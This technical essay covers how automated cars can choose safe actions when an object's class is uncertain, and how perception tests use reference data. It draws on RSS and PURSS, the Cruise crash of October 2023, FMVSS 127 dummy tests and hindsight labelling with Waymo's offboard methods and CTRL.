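An automated car often has to act before it knows what an object is. One way to choose an action is to list, for every class the object might still belong to, the actions that would be safe, and to take only an action that appears on every list. The set of classes that remain possible is the class superset, and the rule is:

A(C) = the actions that belong to Safe(c) for every class c in C

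Safe(c) is the set of actions that are safe if the object belongs to class c. The car may take only actions that are in Safe(c) for every class c in the class superset C, and A(C) is the set of these actions. Adding a class to C can therefore remove actions from A(C) but never add any. If C contains the true class, every action in A(C) is safe for the object, even if nobody ever learns which class that is. The guarantee fails if C omits the true class or Safe(c) rests on a wrong assumption about how such objects move. A(C) can also be empty, which usually means that the car reacted too late.

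### A car at 20 m/s and an object beside the lane

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 7 m/s² stops in 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 m, ignoring reaction time, which would add 10 m if it were half a second. A stationary object beside the lane may be a pedestrian, a cyclist waiting on the saddle or a parked vehicle. We assume that a pedestrian can set off at 2 m/s at once, that a cyclist accelerates from rest at 1.5 m/s², and that a parked vehicle stays put but its door may swing out by 1 m. The table shows how far into the road each could reach before the car arrives if it doesn't slow down.

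| Distance to object | Car arrives after | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Parked vehicle | Class that sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.25 s | 0.5 m | 0.05 m | 1.0 m | parked vehicle |
| 15 m | 0.75 s | 1.5 m | 0.4 m | 1.0 m | pedestrian |
| 29 m | 1.4 s | 2.9 m | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | pedestrian |
| 45 m | 2.25 s | 4.5 m | 3.8 m | 1.0 m | pedestrian |
| 60 m | 3.0 s | 6.0 m | 6.8 m | 1.0 m | cyclist |
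| 80 m | 4.0 s | 8.0 m | 12.0 m | 1.0 m | cyclist |

A possible pedestrian sets the limit from 10 m to about 53 m, a possible cyclist beyond that, and a possible car door below 10 m. Beyond 29 m the car can still stop, so it can keep its speed for now whatever the object is. At 29 m it must either brake or carry on. To carry on, it needs at least 2.9 m between its path and the object if the object could be a pedestrian, 1.5 m if the system has ruled out a pedestrian, and 1 m if only a parked vehicle remains possible.

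Suppose the object is 2 m from the car's path. With all three classes in the superset, the car may not pass at 20 m/s. A car at speed v covers its stopping distance in v/14 seconds, and a pedestrian walks v/7 metres in that time, so the highest permitted speed in m/s is seven times the gap in metres, or 14 m/s (50 km/h). If the car slows at a comfortable 2 m/s², it has to start about 65 m before the object. Slowing down, passing and speeding up again adds about 1.2 seconds to the trip. If the system recognises the object as a parked van earlier, the car can speed up again sooner.

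If the system first detects the object at 25 m, no action is safe for every class, because the car can't stop in time and a pedestrian could walk 2.5 m before it arrives. The car's best option is to brake hard to reduce the force of a possible impact. The rule is therefore useful only together with a requirement on how early the system detects objects.

The example covers only a person who moves straight into the road and might be hit by the front of the car. A cyclist riding towards the car shortens the time available, so this case needs a separate calculation.

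### Safe actions when perception is imperfect

Researchers first worked out this approach for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. One RSS rule sets the minimum safe distance to the car in front as the distance the following car covers while reacting, plus its braking distance, minus the braking distance of the car in front. The formula assumes that the following car measures everything correctly.

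In 2020, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues dropped that assumption in *PURSS* ("perceptual uncertainty aware" RSS). Their system keeps every description of the scene that is credible at a chosen confidence level, using broader classes instead of specific ones and ranges instead of single numbers. The car may take only actions that are safe for all of these descriptions.

In their example, the car in front is measured at 30 m/s, with a variance of 1. Its speed is 29 to 31 m/s at 68% confidence and 28 to 32 m/s at 95%. The lower end matters because a slower car needs less distance to stop. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in 64 m from 30 m/s but in 56 m from 28 m/s, so the car behind has to keep an extra 8 m at 95% confidence, or 4 m at 68%.

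The same idea can be used to test perception by comparing the actions allowed by the system's description of the scene with those allowed by the reference description. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the system may cause a safety risk if its description allows an action that the reference forbids. In the example above, mistaking a pedestrian for a parked vehicle is dangerous if the pedestrian is 2 m from the car's path, but makes no difference at 4 m, where the car may pass either one at 20 m/s. Salay and his co-workers also graded such errors by "incurred severity", the difference between the worst harm that could follow from the system's description and the worst that could follow from the reference. They tried this measure on road users whose class was uncertain. The calculation requires knowing how the planning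 software chooses actions, which a supplier of perception software may not know.

This test also works with contested labels. If annotators are divided between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the reference can be the superset of both, and the system passes if it allows nothing that is forbidden for either class. But as with soft labels, a system with better evidence than the annotators may be penalised for a correct answer.

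### Deciding which classes remain possible

The simplest method is to keep every class whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the classifier gives the object beside the lane 0.68 for parked vehicle, 0.30 for cyclist and 0.02 for pedestrian. With a threshold of 0.05, pedestrian is dropped and the car may pass at 20 m/s with a gap of 2 m, whereas with a threshold of 0.01, pedestrian is kept and the car must slow to 14 m/s. The threshold should therefore be lowest for the class that restricts the car most. Wrongly dropping parked vehicle would do little harm here, because any action that allows for a pedestrian 2 m away also allows for an opening car door.

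Raw scores are a poor basis for such a threshold. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,118 hours of Lyft driving data that included class probabilities. The most likely class had an average probability above 90%, even though the predicted class sometimes changed. In one case, the classifier labeled a pedestrian waiting to cross right beside the vehicle as a car. A threshold of 0.05 would probably have removed the correct class there.

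The conformal prediction sets described earlier replace the guessed threshold with one calculated from labelled objects. Their guarantee is only an average, so an owner can ask for a separate guarantee for each class, for example that the set contains "pedestrian" for 99.9% of pedestrians. Label errors limit how high a percentage testers can confirm.

Ivanovic and colleagues' figures indicate how many classes a set needs to include. They evaluated a production perception system in Tokyo against human labels, using 11 classes. The correct class was the system's first choice for 96.8% of objects, in its top two for 97.7%, in its top three for 99.2% and in its top five for 99.6%. Even a set of five would therefore have missed the correct class for one object in 250. Some of these misses may be label errors. The figures are also averages over all classes, and cars made up 82% of the road users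 in the same team's Tokyo dataset, so the average could hide a worse result for pedestrians.

A class tree handles doubt by moving to a broader class. Its lowest level might contain pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle, with "person" above the first two and "road user" above all three. The system returns the narrowest class whose total probability is high enough. With a threshold of 95% and scores of 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.42 for cyclist and 0.03 for vehicle, it returns "person", which has 97%. With the earlier scores, vehicle and cyclist together have 98%, but no branch contains only these two, so the system has to return "road user", which also includes pedestrian. A tree can therefore be more cautious than a method that can return any combination of classes, but developers can write and check a rule for each branch in advance.

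Czarnecki derives requirements from such a tree in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*. The first split is whether something obstructs the lane ahead, and the second is whether the obstruction is static or a vehicle to follow. For the first, he requires an error probability of 10⁻⁹, a distance accurate to 5 cm, and validity all the time. For the second, he accepts 10⁻⁴, 25 cm and 90% of the time, because the car can treat a doubtful vehicle as a static obstruction and stop. The strictest requirements therefore apply to the question that annotators dispute least. But he concluded that nobody could yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, and saw its use in anticipating risks further ahead.

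Comparing data from different sensors can restore a class that the classifier has wrongly dropped. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an overview of the RSS model, mentions inconsistencies between types of sensor data as a sign of uncertainty. If the camera software assigns high confidence to "vehicle" but the lidar points span only half a metre, "pedestrian" should stay in the set of possible classes.

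### Keeping the track when the class changes

A class superset limits the damage from a wrong class at one moment. The system also needs to keep an object's track when its class changes, because the object's past positions are the best evidence of where it is going. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded those positions each time the class changed.

Changes of class are common enough to plan for. Ivanovic and colleagues found them in 2.1% of the objects in the Lyft data. Most were between "unknown" and a known class, but 14,500 objects changed from one known class to another. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of the changes, evidently because the wrong classes tended to last longer than that.

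Long-lasting errors also cause trouble when a system updates its belief about the class from frame to frame as if the frames were independent. Suppose a classifier outputs "vehicle" for 90% of parked vehicles and 5% of pedestrians. Under that assumption, each "vehicle" output multiplies the odds of a vehicle by 18. If the odds start even, the probability of a pedestrian is 5.3% after one frame and 0.3% after two. At ten frames a second, a system that drops classes below 1% would remove "pedestrian" from the superset within a fifth of a second. But if a dark coat misled the classifier in the first frame, it will probably do so in the second, so the second output adds little evidence. A developer can give each further frame less weight, or keep "pedestrian" in the superset until a different kind of evidence, such as a view of the wheels, rules it out.

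Prediction software can take the probabilities of all the classes as an input instead of switching between classes. HAICU, a forecasting model by Ivanovic and colleagues, attaches these probabilities to the object's position and speed at each moment. For every object, it uses the same simple movement model, which allows movement in any direction, because a model made for cars would rule out some of the ways a pedestrian can move. A change of class then alters only the probabilities and leaves the object's history intact.

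*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares HAICU with Trajectron++, the model it is based on, using the Tokyo data. Each model made five predictions, and the error is the average distance between the best one and the real path. Over three seconds, the error was 0.63 m for HAICU and 0.72 m for Trajectron++. Over eight seconds, it was 5.00 m and 5.62 m, but the standard errors were almost 0.4 m, so that comparison is inconclusive. Position and speed are uncertain too, and *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that passing on that uncertainty in a similar way produced less overconfident predictions.

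An assessor can test whether a system keeps its tracks without knowing any true class. Here are two requirements of this kind, with illustrative figures:

1. *A change of class shall not erase movement.* When the class of a tracked object changes, the system's estimates of its position and speed shall stay within 20 cm and 0.3 m/s of what they would have been without the change, and its predicted path shall continue to use the earlier positions.

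The assessor replays a recording twice. In the second run, a script overwrites an object's class at random moments, for example from "vehicle" to "other" and back. The first run is the baseline, so any difference in the second comes from the class change. Uber's March 2018 software would have failed this test at the first overwritten frame.

2. *A nearby object shall not vanish.* When the system stops detecting an object that it has tracked for at least one second within 30 m of the car, it shall keep a region in which the object may be. The region shall grow at 2 m/s, or at the object's last measured speed if that is higher, until the sensors have seen that it is empty. While the region reaches under the car or into its path, the car shall not move off from a standstill.

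The assessor deletes an object's detections from a recording and checks that the region appears and grows. On a closed course, a weighted dummy can drop in front of the bumper, below the view of the roof sensors. The assessor knows where the dummy is, so doesn't have to label it.

The first requirement assumes that the developer gives the assessor access to the software's internal class output. The second requirement will sometimes delay a car because of an object that was never there, so it applies only to tracks that have lasted at least one second.

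### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash in San Francisco shows the difference between having a cautious rule for unknown classes and knowing where the object is. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath.

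Cruise (2024) filed a redacted root-cause analysis with California's utilities regulator. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, wrote the analysis, so it is external but not wholly independent. According to Exponent, the robotaxi detected the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before hitting her. It classified her correctly and tracked her consistently until the Nissan struck her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, classification and tracking became intermittent. The robotaxi last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her.

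The software still reacted, because it detected occupied space ahead without needing to classify it. It sent braking and steering commands 0.25 seconds before impact, but the car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her. After a collision, Cruise's software applied a class superset rule that treated everything except motor vehicles and large objects as vulnerable road users, including objects without a class. Exponent concluded that the intermittent classification did not contribute to what followed. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety specialist, counts the emergency stop for an unidentified obstacle among the things that went right.

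The fault was in the tracking of the woman's position. Just before impact, the lidars used for collision detection could see only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the tracked position was wrong and the software concluded that something had hit the side of the car. It was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. The software briefly detected her legs under the car but neither classified nor tracked them.

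Koopman describes the robotaxi's behaviour as consistent with "forgetting" a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away. Remembering her would not have been enough if the software had only carried her last walking movement forward, because it would still have placed her in or beyond the Nissan's lane. The second requirement above allows for this because the region grows in every direction. Koopman dates the loss of the track to 2 seconds before impact. At 2 m/s the region would have grown by 4 m in that time, about the width of a lane, and would have reached the robotaxi's own path. The robotaxi could not then have moved off without further checks.

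Sources disagree on whether better tracking would have prevented the first contact. Exponent calculated that the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid the pedestrian. She landed in its lane at that same moment, so a system that reacts only to objects in its lane would have had no time to respond. Koopman argues that the warning signs came earlier, when she stopped in traffic and when the Nissan hit her. Exponent agrees that the failure to anticipate her movement contributed, but says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had responded when the Nissan hit her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Parts of the calculation are redacted, and a 0.78-second deadline is hard to reconcile with the claim that a warning 2.9 seconds before impact would have come too late.

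In November 2023, Cruise recalled its cars to update the software. In its own summary of the findings, Cruise blamed the map and the car's mistaken detection of a side impact, and said that the car had accurately classified and tracked both road users before the first collision. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened a separate investigation on 16 October. According to Fortune (2023), it concerned four reports, two involving injuries, of Cruise vehicles coming too close to pedestrians in or entering the road.

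### When caution stops the car

Under the seven-to-one rule from the worked example, a car may pass a possible pedestrian standing 1 m from its path at no more than 7 m/s (25 km/h), and one standing half a metre away at no more than 3.5 m/s (13 km/h). Most pavements have somebody that close every few metres, so the car would often have to drive slowly. This would be true even with a perfect classifier, because the rule assumes that any pedestrian may step out at any moment. When the class is uncertain, the car must also slow down for bins, posts and parked cars that might be pedestrians.

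The researchers who developed these rules acknowledge that caution has drawbacks. Salay and colleagues write that more cautious behaviour may delay the car, and leave the trade-off to future work. Czarnecki notes that RSS already makes a car more conservative than human drivers, for example when negotiating a merge. According to *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, allowing for the worst case may greatly restrict what a car is permitted to do and still cannot guarantee safety in some situations.

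Developers can limit how much the car must slow down by agreeing on assumptions that are reasonable instead of extreme. *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020) describes a standards project, IEEE P2846, on the minimum set of assumptions for safety models, such as the maximum speed of a pedestrian whom the car can't yet see. Lowering the assumed speed from 2 m/s to 1.4 m/s, an ordinary walking pace, would raise the permitted speed past the object 2 m away from 14 to 20 m/s. This one number can matter as much as the object's class, so the owner has good reason to write it into the requirement.

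Another approach is to accept a small, stated risk. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) extends RSS by limiting the probability that the car needs a larger safety margin than it keeps. With scores of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02 for the object beside the lane, the probability that the car needs more than 1.5 m is 2%. A risk limit of 5% therefore permits a margin of 1.5 m, while a limit of 1% requires 2.9 m. Under the 5% limit, one in 50 such objects would be a pedestrian whom the car passes too fast to stop for. Most of these pedestrians would stay where they are, but the one-in-50 figure depends on the scores being accurate. *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Wu and colleagues) adjusts the parameters of RSS to the situation, because fixed parameters can be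 unsafe in one scene and inefficient in another.

The system can also focus on the uncertainties that affect the plan. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes judging an uncertainty by whether resolving it would change what the car does. In its worked example, knowing the class of an object 4 m from the path would make no difference, so the car need not slow down to look more closely. At 2 m, the system only needs to know whether the object could be a pedestrian, not whether it is a cyclist or a parked van.

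A person can settle some of the remaining cases. Koopman argues that the robotaxi should have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before it moved. They were connected to its video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. A short wait would have blocked the lane for a few seconds and let them see what had happened. This works only for rare events, because a car that asked for help with every doubtful bin would need constant human supervision.

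There is little evidence on how cars that allow for every possible class drive. Shah and colleagues tested their forecasting models in nuPlan, a simulator in which the car's own decisions affect what happens next. They report that the planner using HAICU's predictions generalised better to complex scenes. In their illustration, it kept smoothly to its lane, while the planner using Trajectron++ swerved to avoid poorly calibrated predictions. But nuPlan supplies no class probabilities, so this advantage can't come from passing on class uncertainty. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, used a real racing vehicle whose software slowed it down when a classifier was unsure and maintained its speed when the classifier was confident. However, the classifier identified the layout of the road ahead, and a race track has no pedestrians at the kerb.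 Neither experiment measured how often a car that allows for every possible class would brake in a city. An owner who adopts the rule should ask the supplier how often the car would brake on ordinary driving logs, and in what share of those slowdowns the object turned out to be harmless.

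## Reference data from instruments and from hindsight

A single frame seldom shows that an object the car braked for was harmless. Instrumented tests and hindsight labelling can replace the judgement of a person who labels single frames. In an instrumented test, the testers place the object themselves, so they know what it is, and they measure its position with satellite positioning or a reference sensor. In hindsight labelling, software or people label each moment of a recording using earlier and later moments, so a shape that is unclear at 70 m is labelled from the frames in which it was 20 m away.

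### A braking test with a dummy

The US safety standard FMVSS 127 includes instrumented tests of this kind. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, adopted it in May 2024 to require automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car's system has to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h). The car must not touch the dummy. A track test of this kind typically has four steps:

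1. A rig pulls a dummy across the road on a belt or a flat platform that the car can drive over. A NIST database of standards used in US regulations shows that FMVSS 127 takes its dummy from ISO 19206-2. This international standard for pedestrian targets specifies properties such as size, shape and reflectivity, so that sensors respond to the dummy roughly as they would to a person.

2. The car carries a satellite receiver that uses corrections from a fixed station nearby, which makes its position accurate to about 2 cm.

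3. The rig starts the dummy when the car reaches a set point, so that the two will collide if the car doesn't brake.

4. The testers record whether the car touched the dummy.

With instruments, nobody has to draw a box or choose a class, but the measurements have to be accurate. At 45 mph a car covers 2 cm in a millisecond, so the clocks of the car and the rig have to agree to within about a millisecond. Small differences in speed matter too. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs 28.9 m to stop from 45 mph and 30.2 m from 46 mph. A car that stops 1 m short of the dummy at 45 mph will therefore hit it at 46 mph if it starts braking at the same point. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to clarify the permitted tolerances on test speed.

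Engineers interviewed in *What does the upcoming FMVSS 127 AEB protocol mean for automotive testing?*, by the test equipment maker AB Dynamics, describe the US rule as unusually strict. They say every run has to succeed, while other standards tolerate some failures. The hardest night tests allow only the car's low beams, whereas some night tests by Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme, allow street lighting.

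A perfect record is weak evidence if there are few runs. A system that hits the dummy in 5% of cases has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without touching it. Twenty runs without a hit show, with 95% confidence, only that the system hits the dummy less than about 14% of the time.

Carmakers nonetheless consider the rule too strict. Their association sued in early 2025, arguing that available technology could hardly meet it, according to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. NHTSA has proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests in which the braking systems of 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light.

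Such a test evaluates the whole car, so a pass doesn't show what share of pedestrians the perception system detects. Testers can measure detection with similar equipment by giving a volunteer on a closed course a satellite receiver and comparing the measured position with the system's output at every moment. They could then check SMIRK's requirement that positions be accurate to within 50 cm, which images aren't precise enough to verify at 80 m. On public roads, however, almost no pedestrians carry such a receiver.

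The larger weakness is that track tests cover few situations. For example, testing five speeds, three lighting conditions, four kinds of clothing and six ways of moving, each with and without a bicycle, requires 720 combinations. With ten runs of each, at ten minutes a run, the tests take 1,200 hours and still include only one dummy on an otherwise empty track. A developer who knows the list of combinations can also tune the system to it.

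### How software labels a recording after the drive

Ordinary driving recordings contain far more variety, and software can label them without the time pressure of driving. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* introduced an influential method at Waymo in 2021, and two papers from 2023 extended it. The work has four steps:

1. Detect. The software searches every lidar scan for vehicles and people. Waymo's version merges five scans, turns the result to ten different angles and combines the boxes that it finds.

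2. Link. A tracker joins the boxes of one object from scan to scan. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *DetZero*, keep every track open until the recording ends, so that a person who disappears behind a bus can keep the same track on the other side. They then run the tracker again from the end to the beginning and merge the two results.

3. Refine. For a parked car, Waymo's software merges the laser points from all scans and fits a single box. For a moving object, it fits a box for each moment, using the scans just before and after and nearly the whole path. The 2023 method separates the tasks. It estimates the size from the points of all views, because a rigid object doesn't change size, then smooths the path and updates the confidence.

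4. Extend. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Once Detected, Never Lost*, continue each track beyond the scans in which the detector found the object, both forwards and backwards, by assuming that it kept moving in a simple way. A neural network then corrects the added boxes or lowers their confidence. Their system, CTRL, imitates experienced annotators, who label the clear moments first and infer the unclear ones.

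Once the software recognises a tracked object, it can apply that class to the whole track. A van recognised at 20 m was also a van at 70 m, where it appeared as only a few laser points. This inference is safe for anything that can't change in the meantime. But someone who is pushing a bicycle now may have been riding it three seconds ago, in which case a single class for the whole track would be wrong for part of it. A labelling tool should therefore carry "person with a bicycle" backwards and decide between walking and riding separately for each moment.

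Later scans improved box accuracy in Waymo's experiments, especially for parked vehicles. With the whole recording, 57% of the software's boxes for parked vehicles reached an IoU of 0.8 with the reference, compared with 49% when it could use only earlier scans. For moving vehicles, the figures were 66% and 63%. Part of the benefit comes from starting with the clearest view of the object, which may come last.

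### Software labels against human labels

The Waymo researchers compared their software with the people who relabelled five recordings three times. Fan and colleagues later ran CTRL on the same data. The table gives average precision for vehicles, with boxes compared in three dimensions or only from above.

| Labels | 3D, IoU 0.7 | 3D, IoU 0.8 | From above, IoU 0.7 | From above, IoU 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
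| People | 86.5 | 60.5 | 93.9 | 86.3 |
| Waymo's software (2021) | 85.4 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 87.6 |
| CTRL (2023) | 90.2 | 66.3 | 94.3 | 89.7 |

CTRL beat the people on all four measures, but the scores measure agreement with Waymo's published labels, which also come from people. Both programs were trained on such labels, so they may have learned labelling habits that the relabellers didn't share, just as a detector can pass the agreement ceiling by copying a convention. The human score also depends on the researchers' decision to rank the human boxes by the number of laser points inside them, as a substitute for confidence scores. The five recordings last about 100 seconds in total.

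The people were less consistent than the comparison first suggests. Their boxes had an average IoU of 0.86 with the published boxes within 30 m and 0.73 beyond 50 m. Waymo's software scored slightly lower at the shorter range (0.84) and slightly higher at the longer one (0.76), although the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same vehicles.

Fan and colleagues provide better evidence that software can improve on a published label. They took 1,000 vehicles for which CTRL's box and the published box had an IoU below 0.7 and asked experienced annotators to relabel them carefully. The new boxes agreed better with CTRL's than with the published ones. Because the sample came from the published labels, it couldn't reveal vehicles those labels had missed.

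Neither comparison with people included pedestrians. CTRL reached an average precision of 89.1 for pedestrians against the published labels for 202 recordings, compared with 82.9 for Waymo's 2021 software. Extending tracks in both directions cut the share of pedestrian labels that CTRL missed entirely from 2.2% to 0.5%. These percentages aren't comparable with the 7% miss rate in a requirement, because a label counts as missed entirely only if none of up to 200 boxes in the scan overlaps it, and even a low-confidence box in roughly the right place counts as an overlap.

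Software labels are useful for training. When the Waymo researchers trained a small detector on human labels for all the training recordings, it scored 71.2. With human labels for only a tenth of the recordings it scored 64.3, and adding software labels for the rest raised the score to 70.0. *DetZero* reports that its labels trained detectors as well as human labels did, or slightly better. Using software labels in a test set requires more caution, because a detector can average out scattered errors in training, whereas each error in the test labels raises or lowers the system's score.

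The most promising way to label test data may be to combine human and automatic labelling. Fan and colleagues supplied one reference box per track, from a moment when the object's shape was clear, and let the software align the other moments with it. At the strict IoU threshold, average precision rose from 64.9 to 76.5 for vehicles and from 72.7 to 82.7 for cyclists. The gain is partly circular, because the supplied box came from the same labels that the researchers used for scoring. It still suggests that it is sensible for a person to label one good view carefully and for software to align the rest. The method suits rigid objects but not walking people.

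### Boxes in the wrong place at the right time

Human labels of moving objects contain the error described earlier, in which annotators fit a box to laser points recorded at another moment. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* examines an example from Argoverse 2 in which the box fits points recorded 30 milliseconds after the moment it should describe. For a car at 30 m/s, that puts the box 90 cm too far forward.

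The researchers corrected such boxes using hindsight. They estimated each object's speed, acceleration and turning from the whole track and moved every laser point to where it would have been at the labelled moment. Then they searched for tight boxes that contained as many of these points as possible and followed a physically possible path. In ten recordings from each of three datasets, the corrected boxes contained between 18% and 30% more of the moved points than the originals.

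Three standard deviations of the original error were 1.4 to 2.5 m along the direction of travel and 0.55 to 1.2 m sideways. The boxes tended to be ahead of the vehicles in Argoverse 2 and behind them in the other two datasets, depending on when the lidar swept past the traffic. Errors were as large for vehicles close to the car as for those far away.

These figures overstate the problem for a typical pedestrian requirement. The ten Argoverse 2 recordings were the fastest in the dataset, and the analysis left out everything slower than 3 m/s, including nearly all walkers. During a 100-millisecond scan, a person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm and a cyclist at 7 m/s moves 70 cm. This effect alone can therefore exceed a 50 cm limit on position error for cyclists, but not for walkers. The corrected boxes are also estimates, because no instrument measured the vehicles' true positions.

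To see how such errors affect a score, the researchers shifted the Argoverse 2 test labels at random by similar amounts. The average precision of VoxelNeXt, a published detector, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. That 4.5-point drop is larger than the 2.3 points by which VoxelNeXt had beaten the previous leader. Real errors of this kind follow a pattern, which makes them harder to notice. A detector trained on boxes that are always too far forward can learn the same error, and it will score better for doing so if the test labels are also too far forward.

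The Caltech pedestrian labels had this problem because straight-line interpolation ignored the bobbing of walkers. Zhang and colleagues tested their corrected labels with a detector trained on a different dataset, INRIA. Its boxes had a median IoU of 0.76 with the old labels and 0.84 with the new ones, which is good evidence that the new labels fit the people more closely. A detector trained on the old labels had adapted to them, and scored 0.80 on the old labels and 0.77 on the new. Hindsight helped here too, since annotators used the full video to make the corrections, and the original errors came from assuming a path without checking it against the video.

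Hindsight software makes similar assumptions whenever it fills a gap. Suppose a woman disappears behind a van and reappears four seconds later, 3 m further on. Linear interpolation gives her a steady speed of 0.75 m/s. If she waited for two seconds and then walked at 1.5 m/s, the label at the two-second mark is off by 1.5 m, three times SMIRK's limit. Labels for hidden moments should therefore be marked as inferred by software and give a range of positions instead of one.

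### When the reference shares the system's blind spots

Hindsight helps only with objects that were clear at some moment. Of the labels that CTRL missed entirely, half contained fewer than five laser points and 90% fewer than 24. They came disproportionately from short tracks, usually under 2.5 seconds. A person who steps out between two parked cars and back again leaves a short track like this. Waymo's software also missed people who were sitting and objects that were almost completely hidden.

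The problem is worse if the system under test uses the same sensors as the labelling software. If a dark coat returns too few laser points, the labelling software leaves the person out of the reference list, and the system doesn't report the person either. The test then records no error, although the car missed a pedestrian. Two programs trained on the same labels will also share other tendencies.

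An owner can reduce this risk by recording with sensors that the production car lacks, such as a second lidar at a different height, a roadside unit or a drone. Human annotators should also search a random sample of the camera images from scratch, since they may notice a person whom the lidar barely registered. If the sample contains many such people, the software's list isn't good enough to support the figure in the requirement.

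### What these methods can settle

| Question | Instrumented test | Hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Was something there? | yes, because testers put it there | yes, if the sensors recorded it clearly at some moment |
| Where was it, and how fast did it move? | yes, to a few centimetres | usually, but less reliably for fast or hidden objects |
| Was it a person, a vehicle or a poster? | yes | usually, from the clearest view |
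| Was the person walking or riding at that moment? | yes, because testers staged it | only if that moment or one close to it shows it |
| Is someone astride a stationary bicycle a pedestrian? | no | no |

No instrument can settle the last question. If testers seat a dummy on a bicycle with one foot on the ground, they can measure its position to 2 cm but still need a guideline to decide its class, because the one-foot rule and *InfraParis* classify such a person differently. Both methods supply the extra evidence for the second step of the ambiguity test, so fewer disputes reach the third step, where somebody has to change the definition.

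### May a system be judged on what its sensors could not show?

Hindsight labels include people whom the car could not have recognised at the time. A supplier may reasonably object to counting a missed detection when the sensors recorded nothing, but road users may reply that the person was still there.

Whether reference data should include people the sensors couldn't detect depends on the requirement. A requirement on the vehicle should count everyone who was there, because the owner chose the sensors and the speed. FMVSS 127 takes this approach in its obstructed pedestrian test, where a dummy crosses the road from behind an obstruction. The car must avoid the dummy even though it can't detect it until it comes into view. Whether that is feasible depends on the layout of the scene, so a mistake in the layout changes what the car has to do. NHTSA corrected an error in this scenario in November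 2024 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024).

A requirement on the perception software should count only what the sensor data up to that moment could support. Labeling conventions can easily determine what gets counted without anyone deciding it. For example, CTRL can infer boxes for objects that returned no laser points, but Fan and colleagues delete these boxes because human annotators don't label empty ones. This makes the comparison with the published labels fair, but in a safety test it would remove hidden people from the reference data before anyone had discussed whether to count them.

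It is better to keep every person on the list and record what the sensors showed of each one. Suppose a hindsight list contains 1,000 pedestrians within 80 m, each at one moment, and the system misses 90 of them. Its miss rate is 9%, which fails a limit of 7%. In 40 of the 90 misses, the sensors had recorded nothing of the person. Without those 40 cases, the software missed 50 of 960 pedestrians, or 5.2%, which passes.

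The 9% is the share of pedestrians the car failed to detect, and the 5.2% measures how well the software used its data. The right response to the 40 pedestrians missing from the sensor data depends on why they were missing. If 25 of them stood behind vans, a better detector would not have found them, and the car has to treat the space behind a van as unknown and choose its speed accordingly. If the other 15 wore dark coats in plain view, the owner needs a different sensor or a lower speed.

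To decide what the sensors showed at a given moment, a project needs a second set of labels made without the later frames. Annotators can label the recording up to that moment before they see the rest, or software can run once on the full recording and once without the later frames, as Waymo's did. Where the two sets differ, the perception system may answer "unknown" without penalty, as long as it doesn't report the space as free.

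The full Tempe recording shows a pedestrian throughout. A tester could require the software to report an object from the first radar detection. The object's movement across the road became measurable soon afterwards, and the tester could then also require a predicted path that crossed the car's lane. The tester could fairly require the class "pedestrian" only once the data recorded so far supported it.
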